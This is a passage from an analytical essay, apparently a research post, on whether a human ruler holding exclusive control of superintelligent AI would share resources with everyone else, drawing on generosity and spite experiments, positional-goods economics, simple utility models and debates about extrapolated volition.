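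A fixed share of 1% of output could still make everyone rich. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 each from that share would require a world economy about 380 times its 2017 size. That takes between eight and nine doublings, compared with about six if the share is 5%. A small share of the sun's energy would also go a long way. Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth, so if a ruler captured all of it and gave other people one millionth, they would have about 2,000 times the sunlight the Earth now receives. For the people alive at the time, the second ruler is therefore nearly as good as the first, and only the third is a disaster.

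### How the rich behave with small sums

Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy tested the generosity of Dutch millionaires in *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015). Each participant had at least €1 million in the bank and received €100 to divide with a low-income stranger. On average they gave about €71, more than participants in any earlier study of this kind. They gave less when the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

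That last result is encouraging, because under narrow control nobody could reject the ruler's offer. It also counts against the third model, in which a ruler who values his own use more keeps every euro. But €100 was at most a ten-thousandth of what these people owned, and they knew they were taking part in a study. The experiment is good evidence that rich people will give away money they would never miss, but weak evidence about how much of a fortune they would think they could spare.

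James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) studied people who didn't know they were being watched. The researchers delivered envelopes addressed to somebody else to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, and varied whether the household could use the money inside. Rich households returned the envelopes considerably more often. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed the difference to financial pressure and the greater value of money to the poor. After allowing for these, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

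The abundance argument would predict this, since people with similar characters behaved better when they needed the money less. But returning a letter tests honesty more than generosity, because the money already belonged to someone else. A ruler might believe that everything belonged to him.

### How much the rich and rich states give

The evidence from larger sums is less encouraging. *Forbes* scores the 400 richest Americans by the share of their fortunes they have given away. In its lists from the early 2020s, most of those it scored had given less than 5%, and only about ten had given 20% or more. Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the ten richest Americans gave at an average rate of about 10%, but a few very generous people can raise an average well above the typical rate.

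Nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars on personal comfort. If billionaires wanted only comfort for themselves and had steady goodwill towards others, most would have given away much more. Some plan to give later, and large gifts are hard to make well, though a superintelligence would remove that difficulty. But much of a billionaire's wealth is usually shares that bring control of a company. The owner may want that control to pursue an ambitious project, or for the status it brings. More money doesn't satisfy these desires as quickly as it satisfies a desire for comfort.

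Governments give a smaller share. In 2024, the rich countries on the Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor governments, spent 0.33% of their combined national income on foreign aid. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark reached the United Nations target of 0.7%. The United States, the largest donor, gave about 0.22% and cut its aid sharply the following year.

The trend in aid is more informative than its level. The committee's members gave about 0.5% in the early 1960s, when their people were much poorer, and the share has since fallen. It should have risen if voters' concern for foreigners had stayed as strong while their own needs became less urgent. American charitable giving has stayed near 2% of national output for decades. Both records look more like the second model than the first, though aid has done somewhat worse than the second model predicts.

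Aid also serves diplomatic purposes, and voters in rich countries still worry about rent and medical bills, so we can't infer from these figures what people would do if they had nothing left to buy. Cousin_it takes a harsher view. He points to homelessness that rich societies could easily prevent, and thinks that, given history, we can't assume people are very good by nature.

Even 0.33% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year once output was about 1,100 times its 2017 level, after roughly ten doublings. The greater worry is that a single ruler might give a smaller share than a country does, because a national budget reflects the wishes of millions of voters, some of whom insist on giving something. Some people on the *Forbes* list have given away less than 1% of their wealth.

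Bostrom and colleagues' point about zero explains why this matters. Suppose a ruler of the first kind has a million units, with a 10% chance that he has no goodwill at all and a 90% chance that a = 0.01. Other people can expect to receive about 90% of the resources. Making him ten times kinder if he has any goodwill would hardly change that share, but halving the chance that he has none would raise it to about 95%.

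### Competition for the surplus

Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner because of the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher* applies this remark to automation. It imagines about 10,000 people who own all the advanced AI and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Abundance would make it cheap for the owners to support everyone else, but it wouldn't give them a reason to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed taxing capital to pay everyone an income, but the essay argues that this plan relies on the owners' benevolence.

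Cousin_it adds that if several rulers compete, they might not be able to be generous. Those who spend resources on ordinary people would fall behind those who spend them on weapons and growth. He argues that competition can consume any amount of wealth, so the winners would probably be the rulers who cared least about everyone else. Herd replies that rivals can't build weapons forever without using them, and that the situation would probably become stable somehow. Until then, Herd argues, even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had.

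Both views could be right about different periods. Cousin_it concedes that one powerful and benevolent ruler might be able to share wealth with everyone, so his objection is strongest when there are several rulers, or when a single ruler is still fighting for control.

Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the result depends on security. If war is possible and nobody's property is safe, a group that uses resources to support a larger population has less left for defence. One group can multiply until its members are poor while another stays small and rich, provided property is secure. He was unsure whether wealth would be secure between stars. Attacks over such distances would take a lot of resources, but a captured star yields energy for billions of years, so even a very wasteful attack could gain more energy than it used.

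He also described a problem that even a generous ruler with no rivals would face. Suppose the ruler sets aside a fixed fund and divides it equally among all minds, including digital ones. Anyone who can afford to run another mind has a reason to create one, because each new mind receives a share. The population grows until a share barely covers the cost of existing. If the fund pays $40,000 a year to each of eight billion people and a digital mind costs $40 a year to run, the population could grow a thousandfold, to eight trillion minds with $40 each, leaving the original eight billion people destitute.

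This is easier to prevent than war. Shulman suggests requiring parents to give each new mind a minimum amount of wealth, and Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar rule. A ruler nobody could overrule would have no trouble enforcing it. But besides goodwill, he would need to think of the problem or ask his AI about it.

### New creatures instead of existing people

Cousin_it's fear that new creatures might replace us applies even when the ruler is secure and wants to be generous. The ruler might instead keep some existing people and discard the rest.

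The new creatures might also need far fewer resources than humans do. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the resources within humanity's reach could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives, or at least about 10⁵⁸ digital minds. A ruler who wanted as much happiness as possible could therefore support about 10²³ times as many lives with the same resources by choosing digital ones.

The ruler looked generous in the first model, but existing people might still get nothing, because the model counts resources for "others" without specifying who they are. If the ruler's concern for existing people and his concern for new creatures both stay constant, everything he gives away goes to whichever group he values more per unit spent. The third model's all-or-nothing result then applies to how he divides his giving between the two groups.

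Existing people would be safer if the ruler had a limited loyalty to them in particular. Let x be what he gives them and z what he spends on new creatures or any other project that he always wants more of. If his satisfaction is

U = ln(c) + a·ln(x) + b·z,

he keeps c = 1/b, gives existing people x = a/b, and spends everything else on the project. Suppose that one unit equals the world's present economic output, and that a = 0.01. With a weak desire for the project, b = 0.000001, existing people receive 10,000 times the world's present output. With a strong one, b = 1, they receive a hundredth of the present output, and most of them would probably starve.

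A ruler who was obsessed with his project and only mildly fond of existing people would endanger them. A ruler with ordinary attachments could leave people the whole solar system and give up at most one star in 10¹⁸, since Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. Many people have parents, children or friends they would not trade for happier strangers. A ruler who felt the same would probably protect at least some of the people already alive, though perhaps only his own family and nation.

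### A comfortable Earth and the rest of the universe

So far, the argument has been about the people alive when the ruler takes control. Giving them good lives takes a small share of his resources, so he can do it with little goodwill as long as no stronger desire interferes. But the last model also shows how he would use the rest. Suppose R is 10¹⁸ stars and his desire for the project is extremely weak, with b equal to one billionth per star. He keeps a billion stars, gives existing people ten million, and devotes all but about a billionth of the total to the project. Because his other desires are already satisfied, a desire he hardly notices in daily life determines how he uses nearly all the stars.

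On views where scale matters, such as the total view, almost all of the future's value depends on what that project is. It might be to fill the galaxies with flourishing beings, but it might equally be to build a religious monument, run an enormous scientific experiment or keep lifeless planets as a nature reserve. A selfish ruler could also leave the rest of the universe empty, although the traditional argument assumes he has to use it for something.

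Ordinary goodwill may not make a ruler generous at this scale, because people's concern often hardly increases with the number of beings affected. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Such surveys measure people's values only crudely, and respondents might answer differently after more thought. But a ruler whose concern for people also hardly increased with their number might be satisfied with ten billion happy lives and see no reason to create a trillion more.

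A kind ruler could also make a factual mistake about who can suffer. Bostrom and colleagues warn that digital minds might run unseen inside a processor, without a face or voice to show distress, and that somebody could create vast numbers of them cheaply. If the ruler wrongly believed that such minds felt nothing, he might use them throughout the galaxies without knowing he was causing harm, and more goodwill towards humans would not correct his mistake.

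The same ruler could therefore deserve his subjects' gratitude and still achieve only a tiny part of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is a future of this kind. People who think the quality of lives matters much more than their number would judge him less severely. If he left people on Earth poor, they could complain to him, but nobody would complain about an empty galaxy, so he might never learn that there was anything to reconsider unless he asked.

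## Desires for status and dominance that abundance cannot satisfy

A ruler who is rich enough can have palaces and still be generous to other people. Generosity is harder if he wants to stand above everyone else, because whatever he gives them brings them closer to his level.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional when people value them, directly or indirectly, because they are scarce. He argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. A reference entry on the *positional economy* gives the example of a company's presidency, which not everyone can hold however much the company produces.

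Frank (2004), in *Are Positional Externalities Different from Other Externalities?*, defines a positional good as one whose usefulness depends on how it compares with others of its kind. A suit, for example, looks good if it is better than the suits around it. When one job candidate buys a more expensive suit, the others look shabbier and may have to buy better ones too, and everybody ends up spending more without gaining an advantage. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that such arms races waste a great deal. A critical comment, *Assume the Positional*, accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that Frank exaggerates the waste. People can also compete in different fields, so a mediocre lawyer may be the best singer in his choir.

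Hirsch's category of positional goods includes things that are scarce because of crowding, such as a quiet beach. Superintelligence could relieve much of that scarcity by building more beaches or simulating them convincingly, but it couldn't make high rank less scarce.

The ruler would already hold the top position, and how much his pride would harm everyone else depends largely on whom he compares himself with. In Frank's example, a suit only has to look better than those "in the same local environment", and most people compare themselves with neighbours and colleagues. A ruler who cared only about outranking his former rivals would have no reason to keep billions of strangers poor.

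### Rank by fear and rank by admiration

In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two routes to high rank. People gain dominance by force or threats, as many other animals do, and others fear and avoid them. Prestige is deference that people give freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige developed because humans learn so much from one another. A young hunter who praised and helped the best hunter could stay near him and copy him, which is why people seek out those they admire.

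Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested both routes in *Two Ways to the Top*. They put about 190 students into small groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked some items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the moon, and then each group agreed on a joint ranking. Afterwards the students rated one another. Students whom others found dominant or prestigious had more influence, whether the researchers measured it by the students' ratings, by outside observers' ratings or by how closely the joint ranking matched each student's private one. But only the prestigious students were well liked.

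The students could not seriously threaten one another and spent only one session together, so the experiment can't show how terror compares with admiration as a way to govern. But it is some evidence that groups don't reliably keep intimidating people out of power.

Superintelligence would make dominance easy, but it might make prestige harder to earn. If an AI cured every disease, people might admire the AI more than the man who told it to. A ruler who wanted respect for his own talents could be disappointed, though people might still admire his generosity or his judgement. If he couldn't get enough admiration, he might try to make people fear him instead.

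### Choosing rank over income

To measure the desire for rank, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds (*Is More Always Better?*, 1998). In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, where they would earn half as much money but more than other people.

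People care more about rank in some things than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises several of these surveys. In the 1998 survey, rank mattered most for attractiveness and intelligence and least for vacation time. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the things for which rank mattered least. A ruler with similar preferences might gladly let everyone be healthy but object to others becoming cleverer than him.

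A larger survey found a weaker preference for rank in income. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 adults in Germany whether they would rather receive €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, or €4,000 while others received €6,000. About 33% chose the lower income that put them ahead. A child's intelligence was the only one of six items for which more people chose higher rank than a higher absolute level. People who often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank in income, which is some evidence that the question measures how much people care about rank.

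These choices are hypothetical, and respondents may not have noticed what they were doing to other people. Anyone who chose the lower income in the German survey gave up €1,000 a month and cost everyone else €4,000. The higher income would also have left respondents poorer than those around them, so we can't tell whether they wanted to be above other people or merely disliked being below them. Only the wish to be above others would still matter to a ruler.

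Wealth may not weaken the wish for rank. Behringer and colleagues found signs that people satisfied with their income were more likely to choose rank over extra money, perhaps because they needed the money less. The evidence is weak, since the relationship was statistically significant only in the analysis with all the additional controls. But if the relationship is real, abundance could make rank more important to a ruler relative to his other desires.

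### Paying to make other people poorer

The economists Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, also tested whether people will harm others when real money is at stake. They placed 116 people in anonymous groups of four, where each person first won or lost money by betting. Two people in each group, chosen by alphabetical order of surname, received larger stakes and a bonus. They ended up with about £11 on average, while the others had about £6. Everyone could then pay between 2 and 25 pence for each pound of someone else's money they destroyed.

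Nobody could profit from destroying other participants' money, but 62.5% of participants in the main sessions did it, and the average person lost almost half of their earnings. Misunderstanding explains little of the result. When the researchers stressed aloud that destroying money brought no gain, somewhat fewer people did it, but the total amount destroyed did not fall.

Most of the destruction probably did not come from a desire to dominate. Participants usually destroyed the most money from the richest, and those without the bonus cared whether the others deserved their money. People with the bonus may have destroyed others' money because they expected others to destroy theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo ran a later version that carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen person per group, so nobody whose decisions took effect could lose money to the people they targeted.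 Almost half still paid to destroy money, and three in four tended to make earnings more equal. A ruler who was already the richest person would have nobody richer to target in this way.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove inequality as a motive for harming others. They paid 40 Dutch students to evaluate magazine advertisements and gave both members of each pair the same expected earnings. After each round, the students could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money at no cost to themselves. They did so in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what they had done, and in 39.4% when random losses helped to conceal it. Abbink and Sadrieh suspected that people enjoyed being nasty, but recognised that some might have attacked because they expected their partners to.

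People destroy money much less often when they have nothing to fear from the other person. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews four studies in which only one of the two people could destroy money, and about 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% did so. This is the closest laboratory comparison to a secure ruler, and it supports Herd's view that fear causes much of the harm people do. But in three of the four studies, some people still harmed others.

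Scarcity may also make people more destructive, so abundance might make them less so. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment with livestock herders in Namibia in which 40% of those from areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23% of those from better areas. Among herders who did not expect the other person to destroy their money, the figures were 22% and 7%. The areas may have differed in other ways, however.

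A laboratory game may not show how someone would treat people they ruled, because a few cents matter little and students may destroy money out of boredom. Jeon and Mago cite a study in which participants destroyed less money when they had something else to do, and almost none when it was described as common property. But laboratory games don't always exaggerate the problem. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies and found that people destroyed others' earnings in about 30% of cases, and more often in field experiments than in laboratories.

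In Karakostas and colleagues' analysis, people who had received an unearned advantage destroyed less. This is encouraging because the ruler would have the largest advantage. But he would also have won a contest, and Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which the winners of a competition harmed the losers more than other losers did. Jeon and Mago also cite two studies in which people with stronger entrepreneurial traits were more likely to choose destruction, which is a small reason to worry about rule by a company's founder.

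### When the desire for rank exceeds goodwill

Suppose, as before, that a ruler keeps c units of resources and gives x to everyone else, and that both his own desires and his goodwill, a, weaken as he satisfies them. Let s be the strength of his wish to be richer than other people. His satisfaction is then

U = ln(c) + a·ln(x) + s·ln(c/x).

Because ln(c/x) equals ln(c) − ln(x), this is the same as

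U = (1 + s)·ln(c) + (a − s)·ln(x).

Other people's welfare now counts with weight a − s, so the ruler wants them to be better off only if his goodwill is stronger than his desire for rank. If it is, he gives them a share (a − s)/(1 + a) of the resources. This share doesn't depend on the total amount of resources, so growth can't make a ruler who wants others to be poor want them to be rich.

Suppose he has a million units, a = 0.05 and s = 0.02. He gives away 0.03/1.05, or about 2.9%, which is roughly 28,600 units. If he had no desire for rank (s = 0), he would give away 4.8%. His desire for rank reduces other people's share, but in a large enough economy even the smaller share would make them very rich.

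If we exchange the two numbers, so that a = 0.02 and s = 0.05, other people's welfare has a weight of −0.03. The ruler still has some goodwill, but his desire for rank outweighs it, so he gives other people as little as he can. He would give up almost 2% of his own resources to halve theirs, even if he had a billion units. He would probably leave them just enough to survive, because his rank depends on having living people below him.

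The imaginary incomes provide a crude test. The choice that put German respondents ahead of others also left everyone, including them, with less money than the alternative. In this model, somebody would choose it only if s were greater than about 0.35 + 1.35a, and therefore greater than a. By this test, about a third of the respondents would make bad rulers. The true share could be larger, because someone whose desire for rank only slightly exceeded their goodwill would still choose the higher income. But if many respondents merely disliked being poorer than others, the true share is smaller.

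The result also depends on the ruler always wanting a larger lead over other people, however large his lead already is. But he might be content with a thousand times as much as everyone else combined. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, other people would then still have about a thousand times the world's present output. If he only wanted to be the richest person, he could leave them even more.

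Abundance can also overcome the desire for rank if the ruler's goodwill doesn't weaken as people become richer. An extra unit for others then always adds a to his satisfaction, while the loss of rank subtracts only s/x, which shrinks as x, the amount they already have, grows. With a = 0.02 and s = 0.05, he would want to give them more once they had 2.5 units. A ruler with a million units would be far more satisfied by making everyone rich than by keeping them destitute. The condition that a must exceed s therefore applies to rulers whose goodwill fades while their pride continues to grow, not to everyone who enjoys being important.

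### What different kinds of pride would cost

Habryka accepts that Putin probably loves the adoration and respect he can demand, but argues that his admirers don't have to suffer for him to enjoy it. He guesses that their suffering would slightly spoil Putin's enjoyment. His argument is most plausible for a ruler who wants prestige, which the ruler could win by giving people good lives, as Herd suggests. Satisfying that desire would take almost nothing from everyone else, and the desire might make him more generous than goodwill alone would. But people can admire him freely only if they are also able not to, so he would have to tolerate critics.

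A ruler might satisfy his pride with a small court. At Versailles, nobles competed to attend Louis XIV as he dressed and to hold a candle as he went to bed, while most of the French never saw him. A ruler with a superintelligence could invite a few thousand volunteers to live like this and leave everyone else alone. Even if he treated his courtiers badly, they would be a tiny part of a large and flourishing population, though life would still be dreadful for any who could not leave.

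Compulsory worship would affect everyone. A weekly hour of praise would take less than 1% of people's waking time, but the ruler would have to punish refusal and discourage doubt to enforce it. People who had to praise all his decisions could not tell him when one was a mistake. If he wanted prestige, he might also find compelled worship unsatisfying. He could then order the AI to alter people's minds so that they worshipped him sincerely, which would remove both their unhappiness and their freedom.

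Forcing everyone else to remain inferior to a ruler could do much more harm than forcing them to worship him, depending on what he insisted on having more of. Differences in wealth matter little when everyone is rich. But a ruler who wanted to remain the most intelligent person alive might forbid others to improve their minds, or allow it only after he had improved his own. If the best futures contain minds much wiser and happier than ours, such a limit could prevent most of the good that was possible, even if everyone's material needs were met.

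Some people might also want others to need them. One commenter on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* remarks sarcastically that people who love to help may prefer a world where some people suffer, so that they have somebody to help. Some people are both destructive and generous in experiments, and Jeon and Mago discuss the possible explanation that they enjoy influencing what happens to others, for better or worse. A ruler with such desires might keep people slightly helpless so that he could keep rescuing them.

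### Simulated subjects and made-to-order admirers

If the ruler mainly wanted the feeling of power, an AI might provide it without subordinating anyone. One of Habryka's commenters argues that sadists want the enjoyment they get from power, not the power itself. Another says that people stop watching a film when they no longer enjoy it, but parents keep caring for their children even when doing so is miserable. This commenter thinks dominating others is more like watching a film, so a simulation might satisfy the desire for it.

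Habryka would be surprised if most people chose artificial pleasure, and he doesn't think every desire can really be described as a wish for the resulting feeling. A proud ruler might care whether his subjects were real, just as a chess player would take little pride in beating a program that always let him win. Also, the simulation would be harmless only if its characters had no experiences, and nobody knows how to verify that.

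The ruler could also create real minds to admire him. Habryka considers this a more plausible way to squander the future than torture, but he doubts that the admirers would suffer. He argues that the ideal source of beef would be muscle and fat that grow by themselves, without the rest of the cow, and that a mind designed only to admire would similarly have little use for the capacity to suffer.

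The value of such a future depends on what the admirers are like. If they feel nothing, the stars that support them are wasted. If they enjoy their devotion, someone who values only happiness might rate the future highly. People who also value freedom, friendship and discovery would think most of its potential had been lost.

The comparison with meat works less well if the ruler wants submission. Somebody who eats beef usually wants the meat and doesn't care what the cow experiences, but a ruler who enjoys subduing people may want a real person to resist and then give in. One commenter argues that terrorising people gives a different pleasure from receiving their adoration, and that some people would want to be tyrants for the sake of it. Removing the subjects' fear or reluctance would remove what such a ruler enjoys. Habryka still thinks the ideal target for terror would probably not be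 a mind that suffers much, though he admits that neither this nor his other main argument on the point is enormously strong.

### Whether pride grows with the number of subjects

Habryka also argues that a wish to terrorise people would probably not grow with the size of the universe. A ruler might keep some victims near him while a much larger civilisation flourished elsewhere. If he dominated ten billion people and 10¹⁵ others lived freely, his subjects would be about one in 100,000 of the population. On views that add up everyone's wellbeing, their misery would hardly affect the total.

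The same commenter who believes in natural tyrants replies that a selfish ruler may not want the large civilisation either. He might save most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small population at his mercy. He would still want few subjects, but their misery would no longer be small compared with the good in the rest of the universe, and the future could be worse than an empty one. Habryka answers that nearly everybody wants children and grandchildren, and that this would fill the cosmos in time. So whether the ruler lets other people multiply matters more than exactly how proud he is.

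The pleasure of rank may also keep growing, though ever more slowly, as a ruler gains subjects. Suppose the pleasure of ruling N people is proportional to ln(N). Going from eight billion subjects to eight trillion would then add only as much pleasure as going from eight million to eight billion. But if the ruler had no other use for distant galaxies, even a weak desire for more subjects could lead him to fill them with worshippers.

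## Whether a ruler's values would improve with reflection and advice

A ruler who planned to fill the galaxies with worshippers might change his mind after a century of reflection and honest advice. Writers who expect control by a few people to go well often rely on this possibility. Whether it would happen depends on what the ruler would want if he reflected as well as anyone could, and on whether he would ever reflect that well and act on the result.

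### What extrapolated volition means

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred decides on box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

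People can also be mistaken about themselves. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts other people, but this is an excuse he has invented because he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He describes extrapolated volition as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

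Whether a ruler's values would improve with reflection may have no definite answer. What a person would want after reflection might depend on chance, which Yudkowsky called spread, or be contradictory, which he called muddle. It might also be so distant from the person's present views that they couldn't understand it even if it were explained. He thought an AI should be slower to carry out the wishes of these distant future selves than to heed their warnings. In his example, if our far wiser selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, an AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have.

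Yudkowsky wanted an AI to follow the extrapolated volition of humankind, and to act only where many people's wishes agreed. The AI would also take into account how people influence one another as they mature. A single ruler's extrapolated volition lacks these protections, so if he would want something monstrous after reflection, nobody else's wishes would count against it.

### Habryka's case for a reflective autocrat

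In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka distinguishes what Putin does from what he would do if he didn't have to hold on to power. An autocrat may have to buy off cronies, crush rivals and fake elections, whether or not he wants to. Habryka guesses that Putin doesn't enjoy the lying or having to dispose of disloyal generals. Without those pressures, his more ordinary wishes would matter more. He has friends, almost certainly loves some people, and probably finds many of the same things beautiful as other people do. Habryka expects that such a person, after becoming wiser and learning whatever he wanted to know, would want a universe of flourishing beings who were happy in recognisably human ways.

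Habryka thinks that most animals and most AI systems would end up with values very different from ours, and that even people's values might diverge widely. But he claims that the traits that make someone a dictator or a swindler don't spoil their reflection so badly that we should prefer the wishes of a random animal or a current chatbot. He is at least 90% confident that this is true of Putin.

Research on winning coalitions supports Habryka's first step, because much of what autocrats do to their subjects helps keep them in office. But a ruler can use cruelty to keep power and also enjoy it, and his record might look the same whether or not he enjoyed it. One commenter on the essay thinks deep cruelty is part of normal human values. When another replied that people might reliably discard it on reflection, the first said many might still endorse it. Nobody has reflected in the way Habryka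 describes, so no observation can settle whether people would discard cruelty if they did.

Habryka's argument also relies on people wanting to know the truth. He expects almost anyone with an intact mind to prefer true beliefs about important matters, because false ones are so harmful. He admits his case would be harder to make if people wanted many false beliefs even after reflection.

### Why the order of changes could matter

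A critic who replied to Habryka in May 2026 accepts that reflection could reform even a terrible person but argues that the outcome may depend on what changes first. The critic imagines Adolf Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and complete control over his own mind.

Whether a ruler like Hitler remained dangerous could depend on whether he gained knowledge or control over his own mind first. If he learned enough economics, sociology and psychology to see that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, he might give up his antisemitism, though he might also erase everyone's memory of his embarrassing mistake. But if he could already control his mind before learning this, he might fear that his values would drift and make him more like the people he hated. He might then make his Nazi ideals permanent before he learned anything that would undermine them.

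The usual definitions don't specify which improvement comes first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists greater knowledge alongside better self-control or the ability to modify oneself. The critic points out that a biased person can explain away any fact he dislikes. So although starting with knowledge seems safer, he would first have to become more rational, which already means modifying his own mind.

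Another participant objected that Hitler would be irrational to protect his hatred. If he hated Jews only because he thought they caused harm, keeping the hatred after that belief turned out to be false would achieve nothing he wanted. This is true, but in the second case he protects the hatred before he learns that the belief is false. The critic adds that even an all-knowing Hitler might keep his hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior.

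Another answer is Yudkowsky's proposal, in which an AI could consider every order in which a person might change and treat any disagreement among the results as spread. If some possible versions of Hitler gave up their hatred and others didn't, the AI would not act on that hatred. But an intent-aligned AI would not have to follow this proposal. A real ruler would change in only one order, which he would choose himself.

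Herd thinks that anyone with a superintelligence would surely ask its opinion before permanently altering his own mind. That makes a single disastrous change less likely, but a series of small ones could also do great harm. Suppose each change reduces a ruler's concern for others by 0.1%, in return for some benefit he values. After 1,000 changes, he retains 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of his original concern. After 5,000, he retains less than 1%. He could try out each change briefly and reverse it if he regretted it, but he would notice the gradual decline only by consulting a much earlier version of himself. Doing that could also prevent his values from improving, since a Roman who consulted his earlier self might never have turned against slavery.

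### Whether reflecting people would agree

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that careful reflection is unlikely to lead everyone to the correct moral view and make them act on it. If it did, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a future close to the best possible. The essay reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts believed this.

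People today agree mostly on things that serve many purposes, such as health and wealth. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about fulfilling people's desires will both support hospitals. Superintelligence would let them pursue their ultimate aims much further, and those aims might then conflict. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires left to fulfil.

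People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same place and are still close together after ten metres, but whose small differences in direction can put them far apart after a hundred miles. If every step went in a random direction, the walkers would typically be about √(2n) steps apart after n steps, which is four or five after ten steps and about 1,400 after a million. But reflection isn't random if good arguments draw people towards the same conclusions, so the comparison only shows how people might diverge.

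Even if there is a moral truth, people might not come to agree. A ruler might find the truth so strange that he did not care about it, or he might avoid learning it in case it changed what he wanted. If there is no moral truth, there is no single answer for different people to reach. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure mattered would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. If they could shape whole galaxies to fit their views, a small disagreement could leave each thinking the other had wasted most of the value they could have created.

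Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance that a ruler's values would improve. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally appears to lead towards them. Much of the progress came because mistreated groups protested, organised or went on strike. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain. Outside pressure has changed values too. The Mormon Church abandoned polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler whom nobody could overrule would face neither kind of pressure.

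Herd is more hopeful. He expects most people to eventually settle on something like "libertarian utilitarianism", which combines wide freedom with concern for everyone's wellbeing, and to keep a large share of resources for their own projects. A commenter on the 2026 debate thinks this prediction is much too specific, because most people care less about consistent values than Herd seems to assume. Herd argues from motives most people share, but those motives could support many other conclusions.

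This disagreement matters much more for reaching a near-best future than for avoiding a bad one. If a ruler concluded that a few million contented villages were enough for the whole universe, the resulting future would easily be better than the empty universe Habryka uses for comparison, but it could still be worth very little on the value scale.

### Whether a ruler would reflect at all

Habryka's 90% applies only to a ruler who reflects and then acts on the result. Suppose such a ruler has a 90% chance of producing a good future, but one who acts on his present values has only a 50% chance. If there is a 30% chance that he reflects, the overall chance of a good future is

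0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%.

The 50% and 30% are invented, but they show how much can depend on whether reflection happens.

Forethought suspects that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is ultimately good, would expect such reflection to leave their views unchanged, or would see their idealised self as an unwelcome alien. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that after countless years of moral reflection they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers. Few people would give the money to strangers for that reason.

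An adviser could try to explain a better view, but a ruler might not appreciate an argument that would persuade him after a million years of thought. Forethought compares this to trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. It also observes that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong.

Herd imagines a ruler who can't easily escape criticism. People would call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and Herd thinks he would almost certainly ask his AI whether they had a point. He could then consider the answer in safety, which Herd regards as close to ideal conditions for personal growth. This seems plausible if the ruler lets his critics speak, but even a safe ruler may silence them, as Mao did when he purged Peng Dehuai.

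### The dictator's information problem

A ruler could avoid many disasters by learning the facts, even if his values didn't improve. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described why dictators find this difficult. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him, because they will praise his policies whatever they really think.

A simple calculation shows how much information this costs him. Suppose a ruler believes that a production target has a 20% chance of being achievable. His officials always agree to an achievable target, and agree to an impossible one with probability q. After they agree, the chance that the target is achievable is

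0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8q).

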